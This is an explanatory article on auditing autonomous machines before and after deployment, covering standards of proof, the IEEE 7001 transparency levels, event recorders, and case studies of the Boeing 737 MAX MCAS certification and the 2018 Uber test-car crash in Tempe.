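# Auditing Autonomous Machines Before and After Deployment, and Who Needs Each Audit

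## Two kinds of audit and the people who ask for them

An autonomous machine takes in data about its surroundings and chooses its own actions with little or no moment-to-moment human direction. Examples include driverless taxis, hospital robots and software agents that operate computers. An audit is a structured check of the machine, or of the organisation behind it, against a stated standard, with evidence that others can examine. Auditors try to predict how a machine will behave before it enters use, and to establish what it did and why afterwards.

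A hypothetical delivery robot carries groceries along city pavements. Before its first delivery, the city council asks what it will do if, for instance, a child runs out in front of it or snow hides the kerb. Eight months later, the robot rolls off a kerb into a cycle lane, and a cyclist swerves, falls and breaks a wrist. People now ask why the robot did that. Results from ten thousand simulated crossings might have satisfied the council, but they are little help to the cyclist, who wants to know what happened in this one incident.

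### Prediction and reconstruction

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call an audit retrospective when it evaluates a system's past behaviour, and prospective when it takes place before deployment or tests the system on situations that have not yet arisen. A pre-deployment audit is therefore a prospective audit of a machine, or of a changed version of it, that has not yet entered use. A post-deployment audit examines what a machine in use has done, in one event or over a whole fleet's record. The two pairs of terms do not match exactly, because a post-deployment audit can use a prospective method, as when an engineer shows the robot a hundred imaginary kerbs in the week after the cyclist's fall.

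Mökander (2023) recounts in *Auditing of AI* that financial auditors at first checked past transactions against a baseline, and from the 1980s also assessed how a company ran itself, to catch risks early. Mökander divides AI audits in a similar way. Technology-oriented audits test what a system does with different inputs, while process-oriented audits examine how its provider manages quality. For the delivery robot, the first kind would include driving it at kerbs, and the second would include finding out who signs off its software updates.

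Prediction works from samples. Suppose the council will accept at most one injury per million kilometres. Cen and Alur treat the question of whether a system meets such a limit as a hypothesis test. A robot with control software *f* complies if *g(f)* ≤ 0, where *g(f)* is the amount by which its injury rate exceeds the limit. The auditor starts from a presumption and abandons it only on strong evidence. If the council presumes that the robot complies, the auditor has to show that *g(f)* > 0, whereas if it presumes the opposite, the company has to show that *g(f)* ≤ 0.

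The choice of presumption matters a great deal when data are scarce. Suppose the company drives the robot 100,000 kilometres and nobody gets hurt. If injuries happen independently and at a constant rate, a robot exactly at the limit would have a clean run about 90% of the time, and a robot ten times worse than the limit would still have one about 37% of the time. The clean run is therefore weak evidence either way. Given this evidence, a council would pass the robot if it presumed compliance and reject it if it presumed non-compliance. To overturn a presumption of non-compliance with the customary 5% chance of error, the company would need about three million kilometres without an injury. Cen and Alur point out that the presumption also affects how much companies disclose, because a provider that passes by default has no reason to hand over more data.

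All this arithmetic depends on a model, meaning a set of assumptions about how the machine produces the evidence. The three million kilometres count as evidence only if they resemble the kilometres that follow. If the robot drove them in a dry summer, they show little about how it handles snow. Cen and Alur therefore hold that auditors need at least "black-box" access, which means they can run inputs of their choice through the finished system and observe the outputs, even if they never look inside. An auditor can then test how the robot responds to snowy conditions before it encounters them in use. Access to the training data alone is not enough, because the same data can produce systems that behave quite differently.

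The cyclist's fall is a single event, so a larger sample will not help explain it. The investigator starts from traces (the robot's log, a doorbell camera, the cyclist's memory) and works back through the possible causes, ruling out those inconsistent with the traces. The distance sensor may have missed the kerb, the software may have misclassified a detected kerb as a ramp, or somebody may have loaded an old map the night before. Cen and Alur concede that a hypothesis test would not necessarily reveal whether a system made a mistake in a specific instance, and that black-box results do not expose the designers' reasoning or intentions. Whether the robot meets the council's limit therefore does not show whether it was at fault on that Tuesday.

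Neither audit can replace the other. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) warn in *Can AI be Auditable?* that if outside auditors arrive only after deployment, remedies come late and harm spreads in the meantime.

### Five parties and their decisions

The *developer* designs and builds the robot or its software and must decide whether to release it. The *operator*, here a supermarket chain, runs the robot day to day and must decide whether to use it at all, and if so, on which streets and in what weather. One company may fill both roles. Developers and operators can commission their own audits, but Verma and colleagues note that outsiders tend not to regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because companies rarely publish the results.

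A *regulator* decides whether to permit the machine and whether to keep permitting it. Some regulators must approve a vehicle design before anyone can sell it (type approval), while others let the manufacturer declare that the design meets the rules and check it themselves later (self-certification). In terms of the hypothesis test, type approval comes close to presuming non-compliance.

*Accident investigators* have three questions to answer, according to Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) in *Robot Accident Investigation*: what happened, why it happened, and what has to change so that it does not happen again. To answer the second, they look beyond the machine. They commonly picture safety as several layers of defence, from alarms and training to management decisions and regulation, each with holes in it, and think of an accident as what happens when the holes line up. In the cyclist's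 case, they would examine the kerb sensor, the supermarket's choice of route, and whatever the council had asked for before it gave permission.

A *court* has to assign liability, which means deciding who pays the cyclist and, in a serious case, whether anyone committed a crime. Courts and investigators may want the same log for conflicting purposes. Aviation separates these purposes. Winfield and colleagues explain that investigators may use what they collect in a major accident inquiry only to improve safety, and that nobody may use it to punish individuals or pursue legal claims. The rule is meant to encourage people to speak openly to investigators, because a technician who expects to lose a job for loading an old map has a strong reason to hide it.

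Robots had no comparable arrangement when that paper appeared. It opens with a fictional scene in which a neighbour finds an elderly woman collapsed on the floor while her care robot, which should have called for help, wanders about the house. Her family would depend entirely on the manufacturer's goodwill to learn what went wrong, and the manufacturer might not have the means to find out.

### How sure is sure enough

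All five decide on incomplete evidence, and their thresholds differ. How much harm people will tolerate is separate from how sure a decision-maker must be before treating a claim as established, and only the second is strictly a standard of proof. A regulator needs both a limit on harm, such as "at most one injury per million kilometres", and a required level of certainty, such as "with a 5% chance of error".

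Acceptable risk belongs to the first quantity. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has long sorted risks into three bands. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a circular on major-hazard sites that it has since withdrawn, describes them in detail. An intolerable risk requires action almost regardless of cost. A broadly acceptable risk requires little beyond good, up-to-date practice. The middle band contains risks that people tolerate in return for some benefit, provided that whoever runs the activity keeps them "as low as reasonably practicable". The UK Ministry of Defence (2013) reminds its staff that "tolerable" is weaker than "acceptable", because society will take an acceptable risk as it is, whereas a tolerable one must be kept under review and reduced further when possible.

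The test of what is practicable comes from a case about an unsecured road in a coal mine. HSE explains that the Court of Appeal weighed the risk against the measures needed to remove it. An operator has to adopt a reasonable safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1.65 million in 2008, and its circular mentions ten as a possible ceiling for the ratio of cost to benefit. On those figures, a better kerb sensor with a one-in-a-hundred chance of saving a life would be worth £16,500, and an operator near the intolerable band might have to spend up to £165,000 on it.

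Courts use the second quantity. In most civil cases the claimant must show that a claim is "more probably true than not true", as the Ninth Circuit's *1.6 Burden of Proof* puts it. This is a model instruction that a federal appeals court publishes for juries in the western United States. Lawyers call this standard the preponderance of the evidence or the balance of probabilities. Some civil claims require clear and convincing evidence, and EBSCO's *Standards of proof* gives fraud as the main example. The Ninth Circuit's *1.7 Burden of Proof* defines such evidence as leaving jurors with a firm belief that the claim is highly probable. The criminal standard, proof beyond a reasonable doubt, is higher than both. Justia's *CACI No. 200. Obligation to Prove* (2003) reproduces the instruction that California judges use to explain to civil jurors how the criminal standard differs from the usual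 civil one.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) counts something as a contributing factor if, without it, the accident would probably not have happened. ATSB's *Investigation report terminology* equates "probably" with a likelihood of 66% or more. The bureau places this threshold between the balance of probabilities and proof beyond reasonable doubt, and treats the figure as a guide to judgement because investigators can seldom calculate a probability.

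Imagine that everyone agrees there is a 60% chance that the robot's software mistook the kerb for a ramp and so caused the fall. A court must still decide for one side or the other. A civil jury could find for the cyclist on that point, but a criminal court would have to acquit. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau could not list the software as a contributing factor, but could still publish it as an "other factor that increased risk", a category it keeps partly for suspicions that the evidence cannot settle.

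ATSB investigators also judge causes link by link. They count something as a contributing factor if another contributing factor would probably not have existed without it, so a chain can run back a long way. Suppose an old map led to the misjudged kerb, the misjudged kerb led the robot into the lane, and the robot in the lane led to the fall, with each link 70% likely given the one before. Each link passes the test, but the chance that the whole chain holds is only about 34%, which would not be enough to make the map supplier pay if the claim rested on that chain alone. It is plenty for someone trying to prevent the next fall, because fixing the map is cheap. ATSB's *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* accepts that different methods will often lead to similar findings but can also lead to different ones.

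### The "AAA" proposal

*Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits* (Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, 2021) proposes a single scheme for both kinds of audit, in which independent auditors check highly automated systems against three principles, called "AAA". Its twenty authors came from universities, NASA, the reinsurer Swiss Re and elsewhere, and included a former chairman of the US National Transportation Safety Board.

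*Assessments* come before use. Developers and operators list the risks to the public, including people they might have overlooked, and show how they have reduced those risks. Mathematical proof can cover features that engineers understand well. For the rest, where nobody can list every situation the machine may meet, the recommended methods include stress tests. The assessment also has to record its assumptions, since a system that learns may change until they no longer hold.

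The *audit trail* is for use after something goes wrong. A recorder on the machine captures its actions and surroundings, in near misses as well as accidents, and the paper proposes putting that data in a public repository with names removed. It adds that a recorder is only part of an investigation, because people still have to take testimony, gather physical evidence and interpret it all together.

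*Adherence* means compliance with the rules of the place where a machine operates and of its industry. A care robot, for example, has to satisfy both its city's privacy rules and the health sector's regulations. Falco and colleagues would set up an oversight board for each industry. They admit that this would mean more regulators, but they judge it worthwhile.

Insurers, courts and government agencies could all enforce audits. Insurers could refuse to cover a company that has no audit, and they have their own reason to want one, which is to work out whose policy should pay after an accident. Suppose a local garage repairs a flat tyre on a self-driving car, and the repair throws off the sensors and causes a crash. Without a record of who handled the car and what they did to it, an insurer cannot tell whose policy should pay. Courts could treat an audit as part of the care that a responsible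 company owes, and government agencies could require audits by law or reward them through the tax system.

Falco and colleagues model these audits on company accounting. They write that the US securities regulator made listed companies adopt common accounting principles within eighteen months of their introduction in 1973, and that people have trusted audited accounts since, apart from cases of fraud. The parallel is weaker than they suggest, because accountants apply written rules that a company either meets or does not. Falco and colleagues want binary rules too, but they acknowledge that nobody had yet written the equivalent of a building code for highly automated systems, or a standard specification for the recorder. Mökander also cautions, from the history of safety audits, that they can turn into box-ticking and give people a false sense of security.

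### Recorders and the IEEE 7001 ladder

The idea of an event recorder comes from aviation. Larger aircraft began carrying flight data recorders, or "black boxes", in 1958, according to *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022), and modern ones store more than a thousand kinds of data. Cars have simpler versions. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka (2017) proposed that every robot and autonomous system should carry an equivalent "ethical black box", a device or piece of software that continuously records what the machine senses and its relevant internal states. In Robohub's *Back to robot coding part 2* (2021), Winfield argued that investigating a robot accident without one is more or less impossible.

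The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that writes technical standards, addressed how much a recorder should keep in its standard 7001, on the transparency of autonomous systems. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), who were members of the drafting group, described the scheme in draft in *IEEE P7001*, and IEEE published the final version as 7001-2021. The standard covers software as well as robots. Transparency here means giving honest information about the causes of a machine's behaviour to someone who needs it, in a form that person can understand.

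The standard has five stakeholder groups because their needs differ: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Developers and operators are not on the list because they have to supply the transparency. Each group has its own scale from 0 (none) to 5 (the maximum achievable), and the test at each level is whether a given feature is present. Certifiers start with documents that show how the developer tested the system, and at higher levels they may get source code and details of the training data. Lawyers get evidence about the company, such as its quality certificates and ethical risk assessments. Users can ask the system "why did you just do that?" at level 3 and "what would you do if …?" at level 4. These are the two questions about the delivery robot, in reverse order.

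A system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a claim of compliance alone means very little. The drafters call such a claim misleading and want the levels for all groups published together.

Each level of the scale for accident investigators includes the ones below it. The middle column follows the drafters' abridged version for robots, and the right-hand column applies it to the invented fall.

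| Level | What the robot needs | What investigators of the cyclist's fall would have |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Witnesses and the broken bicycle |
| 1 | A device that records the scene around the robot before and during an accident, for playback | Video of the kerb and the cyclist |
| 2 | A log, with dates and times, of sensor inputs, user commands and outputs to the motors | The distance readings at the kerb and the signal that turned the wheels |
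| 3 | A log that follows an open or industry standard and adds high-level decisions | An entry showing that the robot chose to cross at that spot |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions | An entry showing that the software had classed the kerb as a ramp |
| 5 | Tools from the designers that help investigators visualise the log | A replay that an outsider can follow |

The important step is from level 3 to level 4. Below level 4, investigators know what the robot sensed, chose and did, but must infer the rest. IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* makes the same complaint about early driverless cars, whose simple recorders showed what had gone wrong but not why. Not every machine needs the highest level. The drafters chose level 3 for their example of a hospital vacuum cleaner because it has few behaviours and does not learn.

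Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that several of the standard's higher levels need techniques that were not yet ready for use, such as those for answering users' "why" and "what if" questions and for the more demanding checks on systems that learn. Some of the levels for investigators were also hard to meet in 2021. Level 3 required a standard log format, which robots in general did not have. Level 4 needs access to the inner workings of the control software, which a robot's ordinary interfaces do not normally provide. Neural networks, which learn their behaviour from data, are harder still, because an engineer can inspect every part of one without understanding what the whole does. The group also worried about logged explanations themselves, because an explanation generated by the machine is already an interpretation and can be wrong.

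A 2022 paper by Winfield and colleagues has since partly filled the gap at level 3 with a draft open standard for the recorder. Data may flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording cannot affect the robot's behaviour, and when the memory is full the newest entries overwrite the oldest. The format has a field for each decision and its reason, but the draft makes that field optional, along with nearly all the sensor fields. A recorder could therefore conform to the draft without giving investigators the reason for any of the robot's decisions. By 2022 the team had built and tested working recorders on two small robots, the e-puck and the MIRO, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022).

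In February 2024, Winfield, Webb and colleagues tested a recorder in a staged accident, described in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (2024). Volunteers acted out two incidents in a warehouse. In the first, a worker in a powered suit scuffles with a colleague, who falls and hurts his back. Later, the same worker is lifting boxes alone and falls when one drops on his face. Two volunteer investigators, who had not seen the incidents or read the script, interviewed the cast and examined the recorder's log, which was designed to hold twelve readings a second, from muscle sensors to elbow torque.

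They explained the second accident with high confidence. Every reading had dropped to zero at the moment of the fall, which suggested a loss of power, and the organisers had cut the power as part of the plot. They could not be confident about the scuffle. The log showed no movement of the suit's arms at the time, so there may have been no push, but an unplanned fault that day had kept the muscle-sensor data out of the recorder.

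The experiment tests less than level 4. The suit's log could record the signals that switched its motors on but not the reasons for them, and a lifting aid's actions need far less explanation than those of a robot that navigates a street on its own. The investigators recommended a fail-safe, so that a loss of power cannot freeze the suit under load, and an alarm to warn the wearer when the muscle sensors have failed.

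## The Boeing 737 MAX: a certified system that had changed

Airliners already carry the kind of recorder that robot designers want to copy, and the same piece of software came under suspicion within days of both Boeing 737 MAX crashes. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in March 2017 as an amended version of a design it first approved in 1967, so the software had gone through a long pre-deployment audit.

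*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) reconstructs that audit from interviews and an estimated 600,000 pages of records. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report as an indictment of both Boeing and the FAA, but much of their evidence comes from Boeing's own documents.

### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function in the flight control computer, to make the MAX feel like its predecessors. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail whose angle pushes the nose up or down. Pilots call this adjustment trim.

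MCAS relied on a measurement of the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A wing at too steep an angle loses lift. The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one of them at a time. Both accidents followed the same sequence:

1. The left sensor gave a false high reading.
2. Once the flaps were up, MCAS turned the stabiliser to push the nose down, without any command from the pilots.
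3. The pilots pulled the nose back up.
4. The false reading remained high, so MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The loop would have ended by itself if the sensor had been working, because the measured angle falls as the nose drops, but a faulty sensor could keep it going until somebody cut the power to the stabiliser. MCAS activated more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one.

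The Lion Air aircraft had shown the same fault the day before. A mechanic in Denpasar had fitted a refurbished left sensor, and on the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the spare cockpit seat, recognised the problem and told the crew to use two cutout switches that disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. They landed safely. The captain wrote up several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches, so the next crew did not know how the previous one had stopped MCAS.

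### What the certifiers examined

The FAA authorises employees of an aircraft manufacturer to decide, on its behalf, whether parts of a new design comply with the regulations. The argument for delegation is that the manufacturer's engineers know the technology best. Under an older arrangement, individual engineers at the company worked directly with FAA specialists. For the MAX, the FAA used a newer arrangement, called Organization Designation Authorization, in which it delegates to a unit inside the company.

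Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer with three decades at the agency, criticised this change in written answers printed in a hearing record (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020). He wrote that FAA specialists now had very little contact with the Boeing staff who made these decisions, and that FAA managers had told specialists to delegate 90% or more of the engineering safety findings. He also objected to the FAA's growing reliance on audits after certification, because passengers fly on an unsafe design until an audit finds the fault. Collins was not a neutral witness, since he had sided against FAA managers in a separate dispute over the MAX's rudder cables.

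A more independent panel reached similar conclusions about MCAS. The FAA had set it up with experts from its own staff, NASA and foreign aviation authorities, and its findings were published as the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). According to AINonline's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to properly assess Boeing's certification plans for it. *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (Shepardson and Freed, 2019) reports that the panel also found that the documents Boeing submitted did not evaluate MCAS as one complete function. The FAA had received information about the software in fragments that went to separate groups of officials.

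Boeing also changed MCAS during the audit. During flight tests, it gave the software more authority over the stabiliser. According to press accounts, the limit per activation rose from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. Boeing had already completed its analysis of single and multiple failures and did not repeat it.

The House committee quotes a presentation that Boeing gave the FAA on 17 December 2018, seven weeks after the Lion Air crash. In it, Boeing acknowledged that its table of hazards still described the preliminary limits on MCAS, not the certified ones. Its engineers had identified false data from a single angle-of-attack sensor as a possible failure, but had left it out of the failure analysis on the basis of "engineering judgment". They had also considered repeated activation no worse than a single activation. That is true only if the crew fully reverses each movement of the stabiliser.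 Otherwise, the uncorrected movements add up, and do so faster when each movement is larger.

The FAA certified one version of MCAS based partly on a hazard assessment of a different version. Vehicle regulators now face the same problem whenever a manufacturer updates a car's software.

The assessment also relied on an assumption by the FAA and Boeing that a crew would recognise an abnormal movement of the stabiliser within one second and respond within another three. In late 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and described the outcome as catastrophic. Boeing noted the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but told the committee that it could find no record of sharing it with the FAA. The MAX's chief project engineer said he learned of it only in 2020, while preparing for his interview with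 committee staff.

The pilot's slow reaction showed that a professional who knew the aircraft could take more than twice the assumed time. That was reason enough to test more crews, although one reaction cannot show how often crews would be too slow. The tests Boeing did run were also easier than the real event. According to a member of Congress's summary in the hearing record, the Indonesian accident report found that Boeing had not simulated a false high sensor reading that set off MCAS. Such a reading also sets off several alarms, and the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that Boeing had not adequately considered how simultaneous alarms would affect a pilot's response.

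Boeing maintained that none of these omissions broke a rule, and the FAA agreed, finding no non-compliance in its draft review of February 2019. The US Department of Transportation inspector general's report *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* later confirmed that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but also that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the Lion Air crash. The House committee took this combination as proof that the rules themselves were defective. It is hard to disagree, because the standard Boeing had to meet allowed a manufacturer to make a safety-critical function several times stronger without reassessing it.

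### What airlines and pilots did not know

Before an airline puts a new aircraft into service, it has to decide how to train its crews. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' operations manual and the table of differences between the MAX and the previous 737, and the FAA agreed to both omissions. The stated reason was to avoid burdening pilots with unnecessary information. An FAA official later reminded Boeing that it had described MCAS as operating "way" outside normal flight and requiring no new procedures.

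Dan Carey, who led the American Airlines pilots' union, testified that Boeing wanted the MAX to feel like the older 737 so that its customers could spend less on training.

Boeing officials met Carey's union on 27 November 2018. One of them rejected the charge that a single faulty part could make MCAS fail, arguing that the trained pilot was also part of the system. A union official, referring to the Lion Air crew, replied, "These guys didn't even know the damn system was on the airplane."

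Boeing made a serious argument that crews do not need to know why a stabiliser is running away, because the procedure is the same whatever the cause. The procedure had worked on the flight from Denpasar. But it helps only a crew that recognises what is happening, and on that flight the person who recognised it was a passenger in the cockpit who had no other tasks. MCAS is also harder to identify than a stabiliser that keeps moving, because it stops and starts. An alert that would have told crews that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft.

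If a safety case relies on the pilot as the backup for a system, the airline has to know about that system. An airline that wanted to check MCAS in 2017 would have needed to know that it existed, which sensor it depended on, how a failure would look from the cockpit and that Boeing had allowed four seconds for a response. It could then have tested the four-second assumption by timing some of its own crews in a suitable simulator, including pilots with little experience. The FAA has since conceded that the industry's assumptions did not cover the full range of pilots around the world.

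Boeing told airlines about MCAS in a message two weeks before the union meeting. But on 30 January 2019 it wrote to the FAA that its reasons for leaving the software out of the manual remained valid, and it proposed the lowest level of training on MCAS, which consists of reading. On 1 March, nine days before the Ethiopian crash, the FAA agreed, with reservations, to evaluate that proposal.

### The forecast of fifteen crashes

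The FAA's first response to the Lion Air crash was an emergency directive, which FlightGlobal dates to 7 November 2018. It reminded pilots how to deal with a runaway stabiliser but did not name MCAS. FAA staff then estimated the danger to the rest of the fleet using the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), the agency's standard method for calculating the risk from a known problem in airliners already in service.

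In this post-deployment audit, the FAA calculated in December 2018 that without a fix to MCAS, the fleet would have 15.4 fatal accidents over its lifetime, killing about 2,921 people.

The calculation assumed that the fleet would eventually reach 4,800 aircraft and that one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly to an unwanted MCAS activation. It also assumed that a crash would kill everyone on board and five people on the ground for every 100 on board. The House committee gives the fleet's assumed lifetime as 30 years, which means a crash about every two years, while Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives about 45 years, or one every three years.

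Either way, the result was far above the FAA's own threshold. According to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*, any figure above 0.02 requires the agency to issue at least a directive, and the MAX's figure was 770 times that. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted ten fatal accidents or fewer.

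Yet on the form recording this forecast, reproduced in the House committee's hearing record, the FAA also stated that the risk was low enough for the fleet to keep flying until Boeing had changed the software. The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because the figure of 15.4 describes decades of flying with no repair, and the FAA expected a repair by July 2019.

A rough calculation, simpler than the FAA's own method, shows how the same inputs could yield both an alarming forecast and a small risk for the months before the fix. If the forecast crashes fall evenly over 4,800 aircraft and 30 years, there is one for about every 9,400 years of flying by a single aircraft. The 387 MAX aircraft in service at the time of the Ethiopian crash would accumulate about 226 aircraft-years in seven months, which gives a 2.4% chance of a crash. At about 190 deaths per crash, the expected loss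 is between four and five lives.

The reliability of such a figure depends mostly on one input, the estimate of one crew in 100. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian that for a different TARAM analysis he asked several FAA pilots, received hugely varying answers and settled on the same value as a reasonable average. The FAA has not explained publicly where its figure for the MAX came from.

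If the forecast rises in proportion to the share of crews who fail, then the effect of changing that share is easy to work out:

| Crews who fail to respond correctly | Fatal crashes over the fleet's life | Chance of a crash in seven months with 387 aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.154 | 0.02% |
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 15.4 | 2.4% |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 21% |

The middle column exceeds the guideline of 0.02 in every row, so the FAA could be confident that MCAS needed a fix even if its assumption about pilots was off by a factor of 100. The right-hand column ranges from negligible to about one in five, so the calculation supported the decision to keep the plane flying in the meantime much less strongly.

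There was already some evidence that 1 in 100 was too optimistic. Of the two crews known to have met the fault in service, one had needed a third pilot to save them and the other had crashed. If only one crew in 100 fails, the chance of at least one failure in two encounters is about 2%. Two encounters are a tiny sample, and the FAA made the calculation only because one of them had ended in a crash, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. But the two encounters were still a reason to try a higher failure rate, as was the simulator result that Boeing had apparently not shared.

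The FAA has argued that the analysis could have overstated the danger instead. One of its representatives said in the Washington Examiner's *'Clear from the beginning'* that such analyses often do, and that the agency had recognised an unsafe condition from the start. Neither claim answers the objection that nobody knew how large the error was.

Congress later ordered an outside review of the method. The National Academies committee that carried it out could not examine the MAX calculation properly, because FAA management declined to discuss it. Its report, *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), makes 13 recommendations about the method in general, including guidance on uncertain inputs, measurements of how crews really perform, and independent review of the analyses. The committee also found that the FAA had only one recognised expert in the method.

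### From the forecast to the grounding

The forecast reached people who could have acted on it. According to the FAA's written answers to Congress, a review board in the agency's Seattle office considered the analysis on 28 November, 12 December and 6 February, with a Boeing safety engineer observing. On 13 February the head of that office met the MAX's chief project engineer to sign a schedule for the repair. The next day, Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, and his colleagues briefed DeFazio and described the Lion Air crash as a "one-off". Bahrami told the House committee that he was not familiar with the details of the forecast.

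Neither the FAA nor Boeing published the forecast at the time, so airlines could not use it to decide whether to keep flying the 737 MAX. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more 737 MAX aircraft between the two crashes.

The FAA replies that it had acted, which is partly true. It had issued its directive before anyone finished the calculation, and Boeing was already redesigning MCAS. But the directive left the software unchanged and again relied on pilots' reactions, the most doubtful part of the forecast. When the Ethiopian flight took off, its MCAS still depended on one sensor and could activate repeatedly. The 0.02 guideline had required the FAA to issue a directive, but no figure, however high, required it to ground the fleet.

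On the evening of 12 March, two days after the Ethiopian crash, the FAA announced that its review provided "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". By then the authorities in China, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded it. They had no better data than the FAA. They treated a second similar crash as enough reason to stop flights until someone showed that the aircraft was safe, whereas the FAA wanted evidence that it was unsafe.

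That evidence arrived the next morning. Boeing showed Bahrami the two flight paths overlaid and reported that searchers had found a wing part whose position showed that the flaps were up, the condition in which MCAS operates. Nobody had yet read the flight data recorder. Bahrami told the acting head of the FAA that they needed to ground the fleet, and the order followed that afternoon. The inspector general later reviewed the delay and found that FAA leaders had been waiting for more detailed data and had not overruled their own staff, according to AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*.

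### Reforms and court cases

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. For critical design features, the FAA may no longer delegate its findings until it has itself checked the assumptions about how people will react. The FAA must also approve the individual employees who do delegated work.

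The FAA supervised the MAX more closely when it returned to service than it had at first. It delegated no part of the review to Boeing, and its inspectors examined each newly built aircraft in person. The redesigned MCAS compares readings from both sensors and activates only once for each high reading. The FAA's supervision of Boeing's factories remained weak for longer, and DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found it ineffective.

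Boeing has not faced a criminal trial. In November 2025 a judge dropped the case at the US government's request, while disagreeing with the decision (Wicho, 2025, *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio*). Civil claims have gone further. In August 2026 Boeing accepted full responsibility for the Ethiopian crash in open court (Finn, 2026, *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*). The same month a federal jury in Illinois awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer who died in the crash (Law360, *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*). In July 2026 a federal appeals court reversed a ruling that had let investors sue as a group over claims that Boeing concealed safety problems (Law360, *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case*).

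## The Uber test car in Tempe: what an investigation can reconstruct

Arizona never reviewed the automated test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe on the evening of 18 March 2018, whereas the FAA had examined the 737 MAX before it carried passengers. Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo XC90 hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h). Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the Volvo with an experimental automated driving system, meaning hardware and software that do all the driving within set limits. Uber was both the developer and the operator. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

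The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB spent twenty months on the investigation.

### The last six seconds

Uber's software labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and the typical goal for that label. The goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, was normally to continue along the lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its positions from before the change.

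| Seconds before impact | What happened | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Vasquez looks down towards the centre console | Inward-facing camera |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead; label: vehicle | Driving system log |
| 5.2 | Lidar, a laser scanner, detects her; label: other, stationary | Driving system log |
| 4.2 | Label: vehicle, with no history, so stationary | Driving system log |
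| 3.9 | Label still vehicle; predicted to travel along the next lane | Driving system log |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Label switches several times between vehicle and other | Driving system log |
| 2.6 | Label: bicycle, with no history, so stationary | Driving system log |
| 2.5 | Label still bicycle; predicted to travel along the next lane | Driving system log |
| 1.5 | Label: other, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around her | Driving system log |
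| 1.2 | Label: bicycle, fully in the car's path; too late to steer around her; the system holds back braking | Driving system log |
| 1 | Vasquez looks up | Inward-facing camera |
| 0.2 | The hold on braking ends; an alarm sounds and the car plans to slow gradually | Driving system log |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the wheel | Driving system log |

The sensors located Herzberg repeatedly as she crossed, but the software never labelled her a pedestrian and kept predicting that she would stand still or move along the neighbouring lane.

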